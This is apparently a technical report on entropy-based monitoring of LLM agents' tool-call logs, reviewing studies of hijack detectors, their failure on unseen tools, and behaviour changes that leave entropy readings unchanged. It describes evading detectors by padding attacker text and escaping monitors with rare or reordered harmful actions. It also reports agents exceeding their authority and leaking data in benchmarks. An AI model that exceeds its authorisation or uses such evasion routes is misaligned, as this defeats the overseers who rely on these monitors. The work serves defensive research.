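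The full-text detector's near-perfect score is weak evidence that it can recognise a hijack, because AgentDrift's generator used different templates for different kinds of session and the detector could learn those templates. For example, the string "2026" occurred in 74% of healthy training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones.

#### Unseen tools and new benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues next hid a growing share of the tool names at test time, as if the agent had received new tools. The detector based on tool order went from the best of the three detectors that don't use text to the worst. Its AUROC fell from 0.936 with all tools known to 0.674 with none known, while the detector that ignores tool names stayed at 0.830. The ranking changed when roughly half of the tool calls used known tools. The order-based detector also flagged more healthy sessions by mistake, rising from 4.5% with all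 tools known to 74% with none known.

The main cause was an input for unknown tools that the detector had never received in training. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, the detector's AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794. It also flagged at most 7% of healthy sessions at any level of coverage.

The detectors also relied on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can control. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text reduced the order-based detector's detection rate from 68% to zero. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

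None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo was not too difficult. The benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, and the study's results cannot show which of these caused the failure.

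AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo under both models. Its developer, Meta, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so this result may be optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was still only 0.096 with Llama. With Claude, it was 0.320 on AgentDojo, compared with 0.054 on AgentDrift.

#### What carries over to entropy monitors

Abbasi and colleagues did not test entropy rate, excess entropy or statistical complexity, so their AUROCs do not show how well the complexity-entropy plane would perform. But the formula for precision applies to any alarm, so an operator who evaluates an entropy monitor on equal numbers of healthy and failed sessions should recalculate its precision for the failure rate expected in deployment.

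The results on unseen tools probably apply to cross-entropy, because the baseline model assigns little probability to a new tool's symbol. A harmless software update could therefore cause many false alarms. An operator could reserve a symbol for unknown tools and hide some tool names while fitting the baseline, as Abbasi and colleagues did when training their detector. The entropy rate and C do not depend on the symbols' names, so neither would change if every tool were replaced with an equivalent under a new name.

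Thresholds are less likely to carry over. They failed in new domains even for a detector with no untrained inputs, and Dubey's monitor had the same problem with a new model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends that operators consider suspending old guarantees after an alarm and rebuilding them for the new conditions. For an entropy monitor, this means setting a new baseline and threshold from sessions the operator has reviewed by some other method.

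## Changes that leave the readings unchanged

An agent can change its behaviour without a detectable change in its entropy rate h, excess entropy E or statistical complexity C. Sometimes the true values are identical before and after the change, so a longer log does not help. In other cases they differ by less than the sampling error.

### Exchanging symbols

Entropy depends on how probable the actions are, whatever the actions mean. Take the two-action agent from the background section, which chooses independently at every step and searches 90% of the time before an update and 10% afterwards. Its entropy rate is

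−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

in both periods, because the update only swaps the two terms of the sum. The agent has no memory, so E and C are zero in both periods. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old is

D = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) = 2.54 bits per step.

A CUSUM designed for this change, with the previous section's threshold of 13.3 bits, would raise an alarm after about five steps.

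Exchanging symbols one for one does not change the readings. Each string in the old stream corresponds to exactly one string in the new stream, with the same probability. The sum for the block entropy H(L) therefore has the same terms in a different order, so H(L), h and E stay the same. C also stays the same because causal states, as Shalizi and Crutchfield define them, depend only on which pasts give the same probabilities for the future. Feldman and colleagues use this symmetry when they count ε-machines, counting two machines as one if they differ only by an exchange of 0 and 1.

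Such an exchange can reverse sensible behaviour. In the earlier log that separates passed tests from failed ones, the toy agent edits after a failure and reads after a success. A faulty update might make it read after a failure and edit after a success, so that it reworks code that already passes. The new stream is the old one with "pass" and "fail" exchanged, so h is still 0.667 bits and C is still 1.918 bits. The values match exactly only because half of the tests fail. If 20% failed, the same fault would lower h from 0.645 to 0.467 bits.

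A sliding window can show a temporary rise in the two-action agent's action entropy while the window mixes old and new behaviour. The rise ends once the old steps have left the window, so an operator who compares this week's log with last month's would miss it.

### Reversing the order of events

An agent that pays invoices might check the invoice, get approval and then pay. If every session follows this routine, the stream repeats the same four symbols, one session marker and three actions, so h is zero and E and C are both 2 bits. If the agent starts to pay first, then ask for approval and check the invoice last, the order of the stream is reversed but h, E and C stay the same.

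Reversing a stream leaves h and E unchanged. Every string in the original stream appears backwards in the reversed one with the same probability, so each block entropy H(L) stays the same. Both h and E depend only on these block entropies.

C can change, as in the earlier example of an agent that works in pairs of actions. Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009), in *Time's Barbed Arrow*, calculate the difference for an example they call the random insertion process. As an agent, it would repeatedly choose among three short routines:

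- read, read, with probability ½
- edit, read, read, with probability ¼
- edit, edit, read, with probability ¼

This agent has three causal states and a C of 1.52 bits. Its reversed stream has four causal states and a C of 1.85 bits, while h is 0.6 bits and E is 1.25 bits in both directions. An operator could in principle notice this reversal by plotting C, but not by plotting E. If the agent runs a fixed loop, such as the invoice routine, C doesn't reveal the reversal either. Ellison and colleagues give the example of the loop 1, 2, 3, which has a C of log₂ 3 bits in both directions.

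A model of the old behaviour would detect the reversed invoice routine immediately, because all four of its transitions are new. If the baseline contains 1,000 sessions and the operator adds one to every transition count, each step of the new routine contributes about 10 bits of surprise.

### Different processes at one point

Two processes can also have the same readings when neither is an exchange or a reversal of the other. The golden mean and even codings of the toy agent have the same h and C but different E. The even coding and the coding that keeps all three actions separate have the same h, E and C, so these three numbers are not enough to identify a process.

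Crutchfield and Feldman propose another number, the transient information T, which does separate those two codings. It measures how far the block entropy falls short of the straight line it eventually follows:

T = Σ [E + hL − H(L)], for L = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

T is 0.92 when the labels are separate and about 3 in the even coding. Adding more numbers calculated only from the block entropies would distinguish more processes, but none of them would change if the symbols were swapped or the sequence reversed.

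An agent's random choices can also move to a more dangerous stage of its work without changing the readings. Suppose the earlier agent still works through five stages in order, but uses different tools at each stage and chooses randomly between two tools at only one stage. Then h is 0.2 bits and E and C are both 2.32 bits, whichever stage has the choice. An update could move the random choice from which of two search engines to use to whether to send a draft to a reviewer or publish it.

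In Feldman and colleagues' diagram of ε-machines, many of the machines share an entropy rate and so line up in vertical towers. A cycle of p steps with b binary choices has an entropy rate h of b/p, regardless of which steps involve the choices. Real agents can be almost as hard to separate, since the successful and failed runs that Cho and colleagues compared had nearly equal entropy rates.

### Content that the coding discards

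If two logs produce the same string of symbols, every number calculated from that string is the same. If each tool name is one symbol, changing the recipient of an email or the path of a deleted file does not change the string. Cross-entropy and likelihood tests detect the earlier changes but not these, because they use the same string.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies harms that often depend on such details. In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent should use the contact record in front of it, but it also looks through private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox. The paper's benchmark has 648 tasks, each with an authorised way to finish and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Its rules identify violations by checking both the tool name and the arguments of each call.

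Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 57% of runs, and five Qwen models did so in 43 to 61%. The tasks were meant to tempt the agents, so these rates do not measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. The most frequent violation was collecting more data than the task allowed, usually in the first half of a session.

Some of this overreach would show up in a string of tool names, because extra searches add symbols. But a monitor that detects changes can catch the problem only if the baseline is free of it. Each model's violation rate varied little between repeated runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02. An agent that habitually collects too much data would probably do so during the baseline period too, and the monitor would treat it as normal.

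Including a call's arguments in its symbol does not always expose an error. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles an invoice and pays the right vendor the right amount, although the user authorised only a review. The same call would be correct if the user had asked for a payment, so an alphabet with a separate symbol for every possible call would not reveal the error unless it also included the user's request.

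### Rare acts

A rare act does change the true entropy, but only slightly. If an agent starts to take a new action once in 10,000 steps, its action entropy rises by at most

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 = 0.0015 bits.

Over 10,000 steps, the standard error of h is 0.0027 bits for the toy agent, nearly twice the size of this change. For the previous section's agent with a random mix of simple and harder tasks, it is 0.014 bits, more than nine times the size of the change. Monitoring h over that many steps could therefore miss the new action, even if it deletes a customer database.

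If the agent keeps taking the action at the same rate, the change in entropy becomes detectable once the log is long enough. For the toy agent, a change of 0.0015 bits reaches three standard errors after about 290,000 steps, by which time the agent has taken the action about 29 times. If the agent takes the action only once, a longer log makes the change harder to detect, because its size is almost inversely proportional to the length of the log, while the standard error is inversely proportional only to the square root of the length.

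Reconstructing causal states does not solve this problem, because one occurrence gives CSSR too little evidence to add a state, and Cho and colleagues' method removes most transitions that occur only once.

The operator can instead monitor how surprising each action is under the baseline model. An action that has never occurred before has very high surprise, so an alarm on individual actions would catch it at once, but the alarm would also go off for every harmless new tool. It would probably miss a harmful action that used a familiar tool in a familiar place.

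Short deviations are hard to detect even when they make up much of a session. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a logistic regression on surface features of the synthetic sessions in *AgentDrift*, which Abbasi and colleagues later used to test detectors. It found 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of partial hijacks, in which the agent takes one or two steps for the attacker and then returns to the user's task. The sessions average fewer than six steps, so the harmful steps were a large share of many of them.

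Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that detectors need to model the sequence of behaviour. Their result shows that these surface features are inadequate, but not that an entropy estimate would do better.

### Harm from the order of harmless steps

Some harms come from combining steps that are harmless on their own. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. Each step could be part of ordinary work, but together they leak data.

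Sequence statistics can detect some changes of this kind. For example, an agent might read one file per session and then either email or store it. The file is equally likely to be public or confidential, and the agent normally emails public files and stores confidential ones. The table compares this rule with two faults. Values are in bits, and the stream has a marker after each session.

| Behaviour | h, file types separate | C, file types separate | h, file types merged | C, file types merged |
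|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails public files, stores confidential ones | 0.333 | 1.918 | 0.333 | 1.585 |
| Emails or stores either type at random | 0.667 | 1.585 | 0.333 | 1.585 |
| Emails confidential files, stores public ones | 0.333 | 1.918 | 0.333 | 1.585 |

If the symbols distinguish the two file types, h and C change when the agent stops following its rule. If the agent reverses the rule, which is the worst case, h and C stay the same because the reversal only swaps the two file types. If both types are recorded as "read", neither fault changes the readings.

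The harmful steps must also be common enough and close enough together to change the readings. With 24 symbols and 10,000 events, the earlier estimates allowed histories of only about one to three symbols, so an operator would miss the connection between a confidential read and an email 20 steps later.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor avoids this limit by keeping a running record of the most sensitive kind of data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action is reversible. The first two entries never decrease, so a confidential read still counts at the end of the session. Hand-written rules convert the record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". A Markov chain for each type of task then gives the probability of a violation within the next few steps.

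The dataset contains 357 sessions in which Claude Sonnet performed 40 tasks in a simulated environment. On the 72 test sessions, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with a false-positive rate of 11.8% and an average warning of 3.7 steps. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6%, with a false-positive rate of 38.2%.

Much of the monitor's advantage may come from knowing the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 communication sessions and in 80 of the 100 data-handling sessions, but in only 6 of the 157 technical ones. Across the full collection, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling session would catch 97% of violations and flag 12% of safe sessions. The monitor's rates are almost the same, so they are weak evidence that tracking the steps within a session improved detection.

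The monitor also misses differences in content. It can detect that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of their labelled violations may therefore be harmless.

### Complementary checks

Behaviour that has adapted to a known statistic can stay within that statistic's normal range, which is another reason to combine different kinds of check. The table pairs each gap with a check that addresses it:

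| Gap | Complementary check |
|---|---|
| Exchanged symbols, reversed order or a different process at the same point | Cross-entropy under a model of the old behaviour, minus h |
| Changed recipients, file paths or other arguments | Comparison of each full call with known legitimate calls |
| Correct-looking calls that the user did not authorise | A model that reads the request together with the actions |
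| Rare acts | Rules or surprise limits for individual actions |
| Harmful orders of harmless steps | Rules for known dangerous sequences, or a running record of risk |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that addresses changes to tool-call arguments. It learns from earlier runs which calls are legitimate and blocks calls outside that range. It checks each argument's source as well as its value, so it can treat an email address from a web page differently from one the user supplied.

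Rules for individual calls work no matter how rare an act is, because they do not average over the log, but they can miss harmful sequences. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) notes that AgentSpec, which checks each call against hand-written rules, does not respond when every call is permissible on its own. *AgentTrust* (2026) says that most production guardrails check one call at a time, and argues for a detector that responds as soon as part of a session matches a known dangerous chain. Such a detector can connect two steps that are far apart, but only if someone has already identified the chain.

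Unauthorised calls are harder to detect. Jiao and Anderson tested three open guard models, which read an agent's session and label it safe or unsafe. The best averaged a macro-F1 of 62.3 out of 100 on six benchmarks. Macro-F1 combines precision and detection rate, and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. In one test, the sessions in each pair had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The guards identified the unsafe session no better than chance.

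The guards' internal states still contained information about the difference. Jiao and Anderson therefore trained a classifier on the internal states of an open model as it read each session, which raised the average to 86.2. The classifier scored only 65.7 on benchmarks left out of its training, compared with 61.1 for the best guard, so it may not work reliably on an operator's own agents.

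## Shifts that have more than one explanation

Suppose an agent's entropy rate h has fallen by five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The operator still needs other information to tell whether the agent, its users or its tools changed.

### What can move the readings

Users may be sending a different mix of tasks. The company that hosts the model may have replaced it, or the operator may have changed the sampling settings, the prompt or the list of tools. The websites, files and services the agent uses may have changed. The agent can also change while all of these stay the same, for example because it keeps notes from earlier sessions.

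Providers don't always announce their changes, or even know about them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. Modified system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

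Sampling settings affect h directly. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and picks it with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose one token decides whether an agent edits or reads. If the agent edits 70% of the time at T = 1, the uncertainty of the choice is 0.88 bits. At T = 0.5 the agent edits 84% of the time and the uncertainty drops to 0.62 bits, while at T = 2 it rises to 0.97 bits. The model's weights are the same in all three cases. An even choice stays even at any temperature above zero, so a temperature change would not show up in the toy agent's even choice between reading and editing.

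### Skill or a stuck loop, exploration or confusion

Entropy can fall because an agent has become more skilled or because it is stuck. A skilled coding agent might fix every bug by reading, editing and testing once. With a marker after each session, its stream is a repeating loop of four symbols. An agent that keeps searching, reading, editing and testing within one session also produces a four-symbol loop, so both have the same entropy rate h, excess entropy E and statistical complexity C. Session length distinguishes them, because the first agent stops after three actions and the second continues until something stops it.

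Real failed runs show similar signs. In the SWE-smith coding data, Cho and colleagues found that failed runs went through the loop between the editor and its results 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 for successful runs. Edits returned errors 31% of the time in failed runs and 12% in successful ones. Failed runs were also 18 steps longer on average. An operator who sees h fall can therefore check session lengths, error rates and success rates. Checking whether the agent repeats the same arguments also helps, because three searches for the same string suggest a loop more strongly than three different searches.

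A rise in entropy is just as ambiguous. Arigbabu tested the measures on synthetic traces from four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Action entropy in bits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1.00 | 39% |
| Can search | 1.78 | 72% |
| Can search and run code | 2.25 | 61% |
| Plans before acting | 2.80 | 78% |

Higher entropy can accompany either a higher or a lower success rate. The agent with the highest entropy was the most successful, but the agent that could run code had higher entropy and a lower success rate than the one that could only search. Arigbabu designed the agents' behaviours in advance, so the figures illustrate this ambiguity but don't show how often it occurs in real agents.

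Arigbabu suggests running the same task repeatedly and comparing the variety of paths with the variety of outcomes. If the paths vary but the outcome stays the same, the agent may be adapting its method without becoming unstable. The success rate is still necessary, because an agent that fails every time also has consistent outcomes. It can also help to look at when the variation occurs within a session, because useful exploration often starts broadly and narrows as evidence comes in, whereas a confused agent may never settle on an approach.

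### A different mix of tasks

E and C can rise substantially just because the mix of tasks has changed. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, analyses processes made up of several components. Suppose task type i accounts for a share wᵢ of all steps and has block entropy Hᵢ(L). If the types are recognisable, meaning that no string of symbols can come from two of them, the block entropy of the pooled stream is

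H(L) = H(w) + Σ wᵢ Hᵢ(L),

where H(w) is the entropy of the mix. An observer first needs H(w) bits to learn the type of task, and then has the average uncertainty of that type.

Dividing by L and letting L grow removes the constant H(w), so the pooled entropy rate is just the weighted average:

h = Σ wᵢ hᵢ.

Subtracting hL from H(L) instead leaves the constant in place, so

E = H(w) + Σ wᵢ Eᵢ.

The causal states of different types are also separate, and a predictor must remember which type is under way. Therefore

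C = H(w) + Σ wᵢ Cᵢ.

For example, suppose an agent handles coding tasks by the toy agent's rule and data requests by the same rule with three different tools. For each task type, h is 0.67 bits, and E and C are each 0.92 bits. The table shows what happens when the mix changes. It also shows an agent whose second task type is form-filling, which always follows the same four-step loop.

| Share of steps | h | E and C |
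|---|---|---|
| 90% coding, 10% data requests | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| 50% coding, 50% data requests | 0.67 | 1.92 |
| 90% coding, 10% form-filling | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 50% coding, 50% form-filling | 0.33 | 2.46 |

In the first pair of rows, the entropy of the mix rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. E and C therefore both rise by 0.53 bits, although the agent handles every task as before. In the second pair, the point also moves to the left, as it would if the agent got stuck in a longer loop.

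The formulas assume long sessions. If sessions have 50 symbols, including the marker, C rises by 0.52 bits instead of 0.53. The entropy rate also rises by about 0.01 bits, because the type of each new session is harder to guess.

In the data-request example, an ordinary bar chart of tool use would show the cause, because the data tools' share of steps rises from 10% to 50%. The action entropy rises by 0.53 bits, as do E and C.

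If the task types share tools, the formula for H(L) gives only an upper limit, because an observer can't always tell which type is under way. C can still become much larger. For example, the earlier agent chooses every action independently but reads more often in research sessions (say 70% of the time) than in repair sessions (30%). If both types are equally common, the best forecast depends on how many more reads than edits have occurred since the session began. Each value of this difference is a separate causal state, even though neither task type requires memory on its own.

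One of Crutchfield's examples with infinitely many states is a mixture of two biased coins. In his model the stream always comes from the same coin, so the observer passes only once through the states where the coin is still unknown. Agents keep starting new sessions, and each one makes the observer uncertain again.

### The agent and its environment

An action stream depends on the agent and its environment together. Consider the toy agent whose tests fail half the time, and which always edits after a failure and reads after a success. Suppose the log contains only the names of the tools. The table compares two possible changes:

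| Situation | Tests that fail | Failures followed by an edit | h | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Easier code, same agent | 20% | 100% | 0.645 | 0.902 | 1.547 |
| Same code, agent ignores most failures | 50% | 40% | 0.645 | 0.902 | 1.547 |

An edit follows 20% of tests after either change, so the two streams have identical statistics. C jumps because an edit now follows 50% of reads but only 20% of tests. No calculation on the tool names, including cross-entropy, can show whether the code became easier or the agent became careless. The difference is obvious if the log also includes the test results.

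*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives a general theory of channels, which are systems that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. For an agent, the inputs would be users' messages and tool results, and the outputs would be actions. Two joint histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. These states and the transitions between them make up the ε-transducer.

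The toy agent's transducer contains the rule that an edit follows a failure and a read follows a success. This rule changes if the agent becomes careless, but not if the code gets easier, which affects how often failures occur. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that, for any given input process, the transducer's states are optimal in the same sense as ordinary causal states.

The statistical complexity of a transducer depends on its inputs. For example, a transducer that outputs 1 only if the current and previous inputs are both 0 must store the previous input. If the inputs are fair coin flips, its complexity is 1 bit. If every input is 1, its complexity is zero, because it always stays in the same state. An operator should therefore compare the probabilities of the agent's actions given each input, since a single complexity figure can change with the workload.

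Observing an agent on one kind of input may also leave its behaviour on other inputs unknown. Barnett and Crutchfield note that infinitely many channels turn the even process into the golden mean process with its two symbols swapped. Two versions of an agent could likewise respond the same way to this month's requests but differently to next month's.

The main drawback of a transducer is that it needs more data. Suppose an agent has ten tools and each call can have five kinds of result. A model that predicts the next action from the two previous actions has 900 free probabilities. A transducer that uses the latest result and the two action-result pairs before it has 112,500. An operator could start with a much smaller model that has 450 free probabilities and uses only the last action and its result. Barnett and Crutchfield also suggest adapting Bayesian structural inference, which averages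 over candidate machines, but the operator would first need a list of plausible transducers.

An agent's actions also affect its later inputs, for example when an edit causes the next test to fail. Barnett and Crutchfield propose modelling such a loop as two coupled transducers, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. An operator could apply this to a log by separately estimating the probabilities of the agent's actions given earlier results and of the results given earlier actions. A change in the action probabilities suggests that the agent has changed, while a change in the result probabilities suggests that its environment has.

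### Four models in one harness

Replacing an agent's model doesn't necessarily lead to new sequences of actions. Cho and colleagues compared GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline, shop and telecom tasks of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. An automaton built from all four models' traces replayed each model's test traces with a fitness of 1.000, meaning it had a transition for essentially every step. They conclude that, on these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

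The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the pooled automaton includes nearly every transition that any of the four models made. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and replay another's. The table shows these results, along with the AUROC for predicting failed runs when the predictor was trained on the same model or a different one:

| Tasks | Replay fitness on another model | AUROC, same model | AUROC, different model |
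|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Shop | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |

The models mostly use the same transitions but with different frequencies, and h, E and C all depend on those frequencies. For example, the toy agent has the same automaton whether it edits 50% or 95% of the time after a read or test, but h is 0.667 bits at 50% and 0.147 bits at 95%.

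The frequencies probably also explain part of the loss in failure prediction. On average, AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786 when the predictor came from a different model. Some of the 36 model pairs did much worse, and the lowest AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing.

All four models used the same harness, so the experiment can't show the effect of changing it. Oderinwale's comparison of coding agents is more direct evidence of that effect, since the same Claude model had very different entropies under two harnesses. These results suggest that an operator who sees many new transitions should check the harness and tool list first. If only the frequencies of transitions have changed, a new model or a different mix of tasks is a plausible cause.

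### Testing the model directly

An operator can test whether a provider has changed the model without analysing the agent's actions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the operator sends the letter "x" to the model and requests one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even if the model stays the same, partly because other users' requests affect the calculation.

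The method collects a group of replies at each of two times and averages each token's log-probability within each group. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To test whether this difference is larger than chance would produce, the method repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates the difference.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 modified versions of five open models. The modifications included fine-tuning, removing weights and adding random noise. With ten replies from each version, log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 0.915. A method that used 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and one that compared longer text replies reached 0.670. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two methods. All three methods had difficulty detecting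 changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with openly available weights. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly, and two others did not reply.

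This test helps narrow down the cause of a shift in h. Log-probabilities use a temperature of 1 by definition, so a change in the operator's temperature setting shouldn't affect them. The test also sends its own prompt, so it doesn't depend on the users' tasks, the agent's prompt or the tools. A positive result therefore suggests that the provider changed something. That may be the hardware or software rather than the model, and the change might be too small to affect the agent's actions.

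OpenRouter connects users to many providers, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through it returned log-probabilities. Their follow-up method, published in 2026, needs only the output tokens. It looks for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. At a temperature near zero, even a small change in the model can break the tie, so that the model returns the same token every time.

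To find such prompts, the method submits each random input three times and keeps the inputs whose replies differ. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial endpoints. The method performed about as well as log-probability tracking and cost a thirtieth as much as the cheapest comparable method that uses only tokens.

### Separating the causes in practice

The easiest step is to record the model's version, sampling settings, prompt and tool list with every session. The operator can then see whether a shift began when one of them changed. This works poorly if several changes happen on the same day. A more reliable approach is to run a random half of new sessions on the new version and the rest on the old one. Both halves then receive the same mix of tasks on average, so a significant difference between them probably comes from the new version.

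If the mix of tasks may have changed, the operator can calculate h separately for each type of task. Suppose h is 0.5 bits on easy tasks and 0.9 bits on hard tasks. The share of steps from hard tasks then rises from 10% to 50%, while h on hard tasks rises to 1.0 bits, so overall h rises from 0.54 to 0.75 bits. With the old h for each type, the new mix would have given 0.70 bits. The change in mix therefore accounts for 0.16 bits of the rise, and changed behaviour on hard tasks accounts for the other 0.05 bits.

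The task types should come from the users' requests. If the operator infers them from the tools the agent uses, an agent that starts using the wrong tools will look like one that received different tasks. Each type's share of the stream is counted in steps, so it also depends on how many steps the tasks take. If hard tasks make up 10% of sessions but take four times as many steps as easy ones, they account for 31% of the stream. An agent that starts taking more steps on hard tasks therefore changes the mix even if users send the same requests.

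Fixed probe tasks keep the requests constant. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) repeats a prompt many times under identical settings, starting each run without previous context, and uses the frequencies of the different responses as a baseline. It then varies the prompt and measures how much the frequencies change.

One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. It can detect changes that leave entropy the same, such as the two-action agent's switch from searching 90% of the time to 10%, for which the distance is 0.8.

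The operator could run the agent on a set of probe tasks every day in a frozen copy of the files and services it uses. If the readings shift in live use but not on the probes, the cause is more likely to be the users or the live environment. If the readings shift on the probes too, the operator can rerun them with the old prompt, the old tool list or cleared memory, changing one thing at a time. These reruns are harder if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

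Probes need many repetitions. If an agent's chance of editing first rises from 50% to 70%, 100 runs before the change and 100 after would typically give a difference of about three standard errors. Garcia-Lorite and Merino list the need for repetition as a limitation, and warn that rare responses may never appear in the sample. Probes also cover only the tasks the operator thought to include. A provider could recognise the probes and keep its replies to them unchanged, as Chauvin and colleagues point out for their own test prompts. Varying the probes makes them harder to recognise, but each new probe needs its own baseline.

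## What tests on AI agents have found

Several studies have tested whether statistics of an agent's actions reveal failure or misbehaviour. None appears to have measured statistical complexity, C, and only one estimated how uncertainty about the next action falls as the history gets longer. The others used action entropy, transition frequencies or simple counts. Most try to predict failed tasks, which are easier to label than misbehaviour.

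### Entropy in successful and failed runs

Cho and colleagues estimated entropy rates for successful and failed runs using the previous three symbols, and the rates differ by at most 0.07 bits. A run in their SWE-agent data averages about 56 symbols, too few to measure such a small difference, so an operator couldn't use the entropy rate to tell whether a particular run was failing.

Action entropy can miss even a large difference in behaviour. Of the 347 DunCrew sessions that Deng coded with four letters, 26 failed. The letters had these shares:

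| Letter | Successful sessions | Failed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| X (explore) | 46.3% | 51.6% |
| E (execute) | 38.4% | 23.4% |
| P (plan) | 11.9% | 23.4% |
| V (verify) | 3.4% | 1.6% |

These shares give an action entropy of 1.58 bits for successful sessions and 1.57 bits for failed ones. The share of planning doubled, but most of the increase replaced execution, so the mix of actions was about as varied. However, a model with the letter frequencies of successful sessions has a cross-entropy of 1.58 bits on successful sessions and 1.69 bits on failed ones.

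The entropy rate h can hide a difference in the same way, because it averages the uncertainty over all the agent's states. Suppose the toy agent edits after 70% of reads and 30% of tests in successful runs. In failed runs it edits after 30% of reads and 70% of tests, so it often edits code without reading it first. After an edit it always tests. Both kinds of run have an h of 0.59 bits, an excess entropy E of 1.00 bit and a statistical complexity C of 1.58 bits. But a monitor that had both sets of probabilities, and tracked what the agent does after each action, would gain an average of 0.33 bits of evidence per step that a failed run was failing.

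Different kinds of failure can also offset each other in an average. Cho and colleagues found that some failed SWE-agent runs were stuck in loops, while in a slightly larger group the agent gave up early, nearly always submitting incorrect work. If the stuck runs are more predictable than successful runs and the early exits are less predictable, the average entropy rate of all failed runs could be close to that of successful ones. Estimating the entropy rate of each group separately would show whether this happened.

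### What predicts failure

Cho and colleagues predicted failure much better when they gave a classifier separate information about each state. For each run, they recorded how often the agent visited each state, along with its message length and error rate there. They also included several measures of how surprising the run was under their automaton, such as its cross-entropy and its least likely transition. The best AUROC on unseen runs was 0.941, on the telecom tasks of tau2-bench.

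The next table compares these features with simpler ones. The first column of results uses only a run's length and action entropy. The second adds the frequency of each action, and the third uses the full set of features.

| Dataset | Length and action entropy | With action frequencies | Full features |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, telecom | 0.725 | 0.962 | 0.946 |
| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 0.724 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
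| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.826 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.690 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| tau2-bench, shop | 0.596 | 0.747 | 0.752 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 0.695 | 0.663 | 0.636 |

The columns use different classifiers, and the first comes from a single test split while the others come from repeated cross-validation, so small differences mean little. But adding the action frequencies raised the AUROC by at least 0.09 on every dataset except SWE-smith. Action entropy measures how varied an agent's actions are but not which actions it takes, and the latter seems more useful for predicting failure. The full features added much less, between 0.007 and 0.053 over action frequencies, length and entropy when Cho and colleagues used the same neural network for both feature sets.

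An operator who keeps only the string of symbols would therefore lose little on these tasks. ATBench, a benchmark that labels runs as safe or unsafe, may be an exception. Length and action entropy scored only 0.555 there, compared with 0.894 for the full features.

#### Early and late entropy

Entropy was more useful when Cho and colleagues calculated it separately for each half of a run. High entropy in the first half predicted success on SWE-agent, and high entropy in the second half predicted failure on SWE-smith. In both cases, the entropy feature had the fourth-largest weight in a logistic regression. These results fit the idea that good agents explore broadly at first and then settle on an approach.

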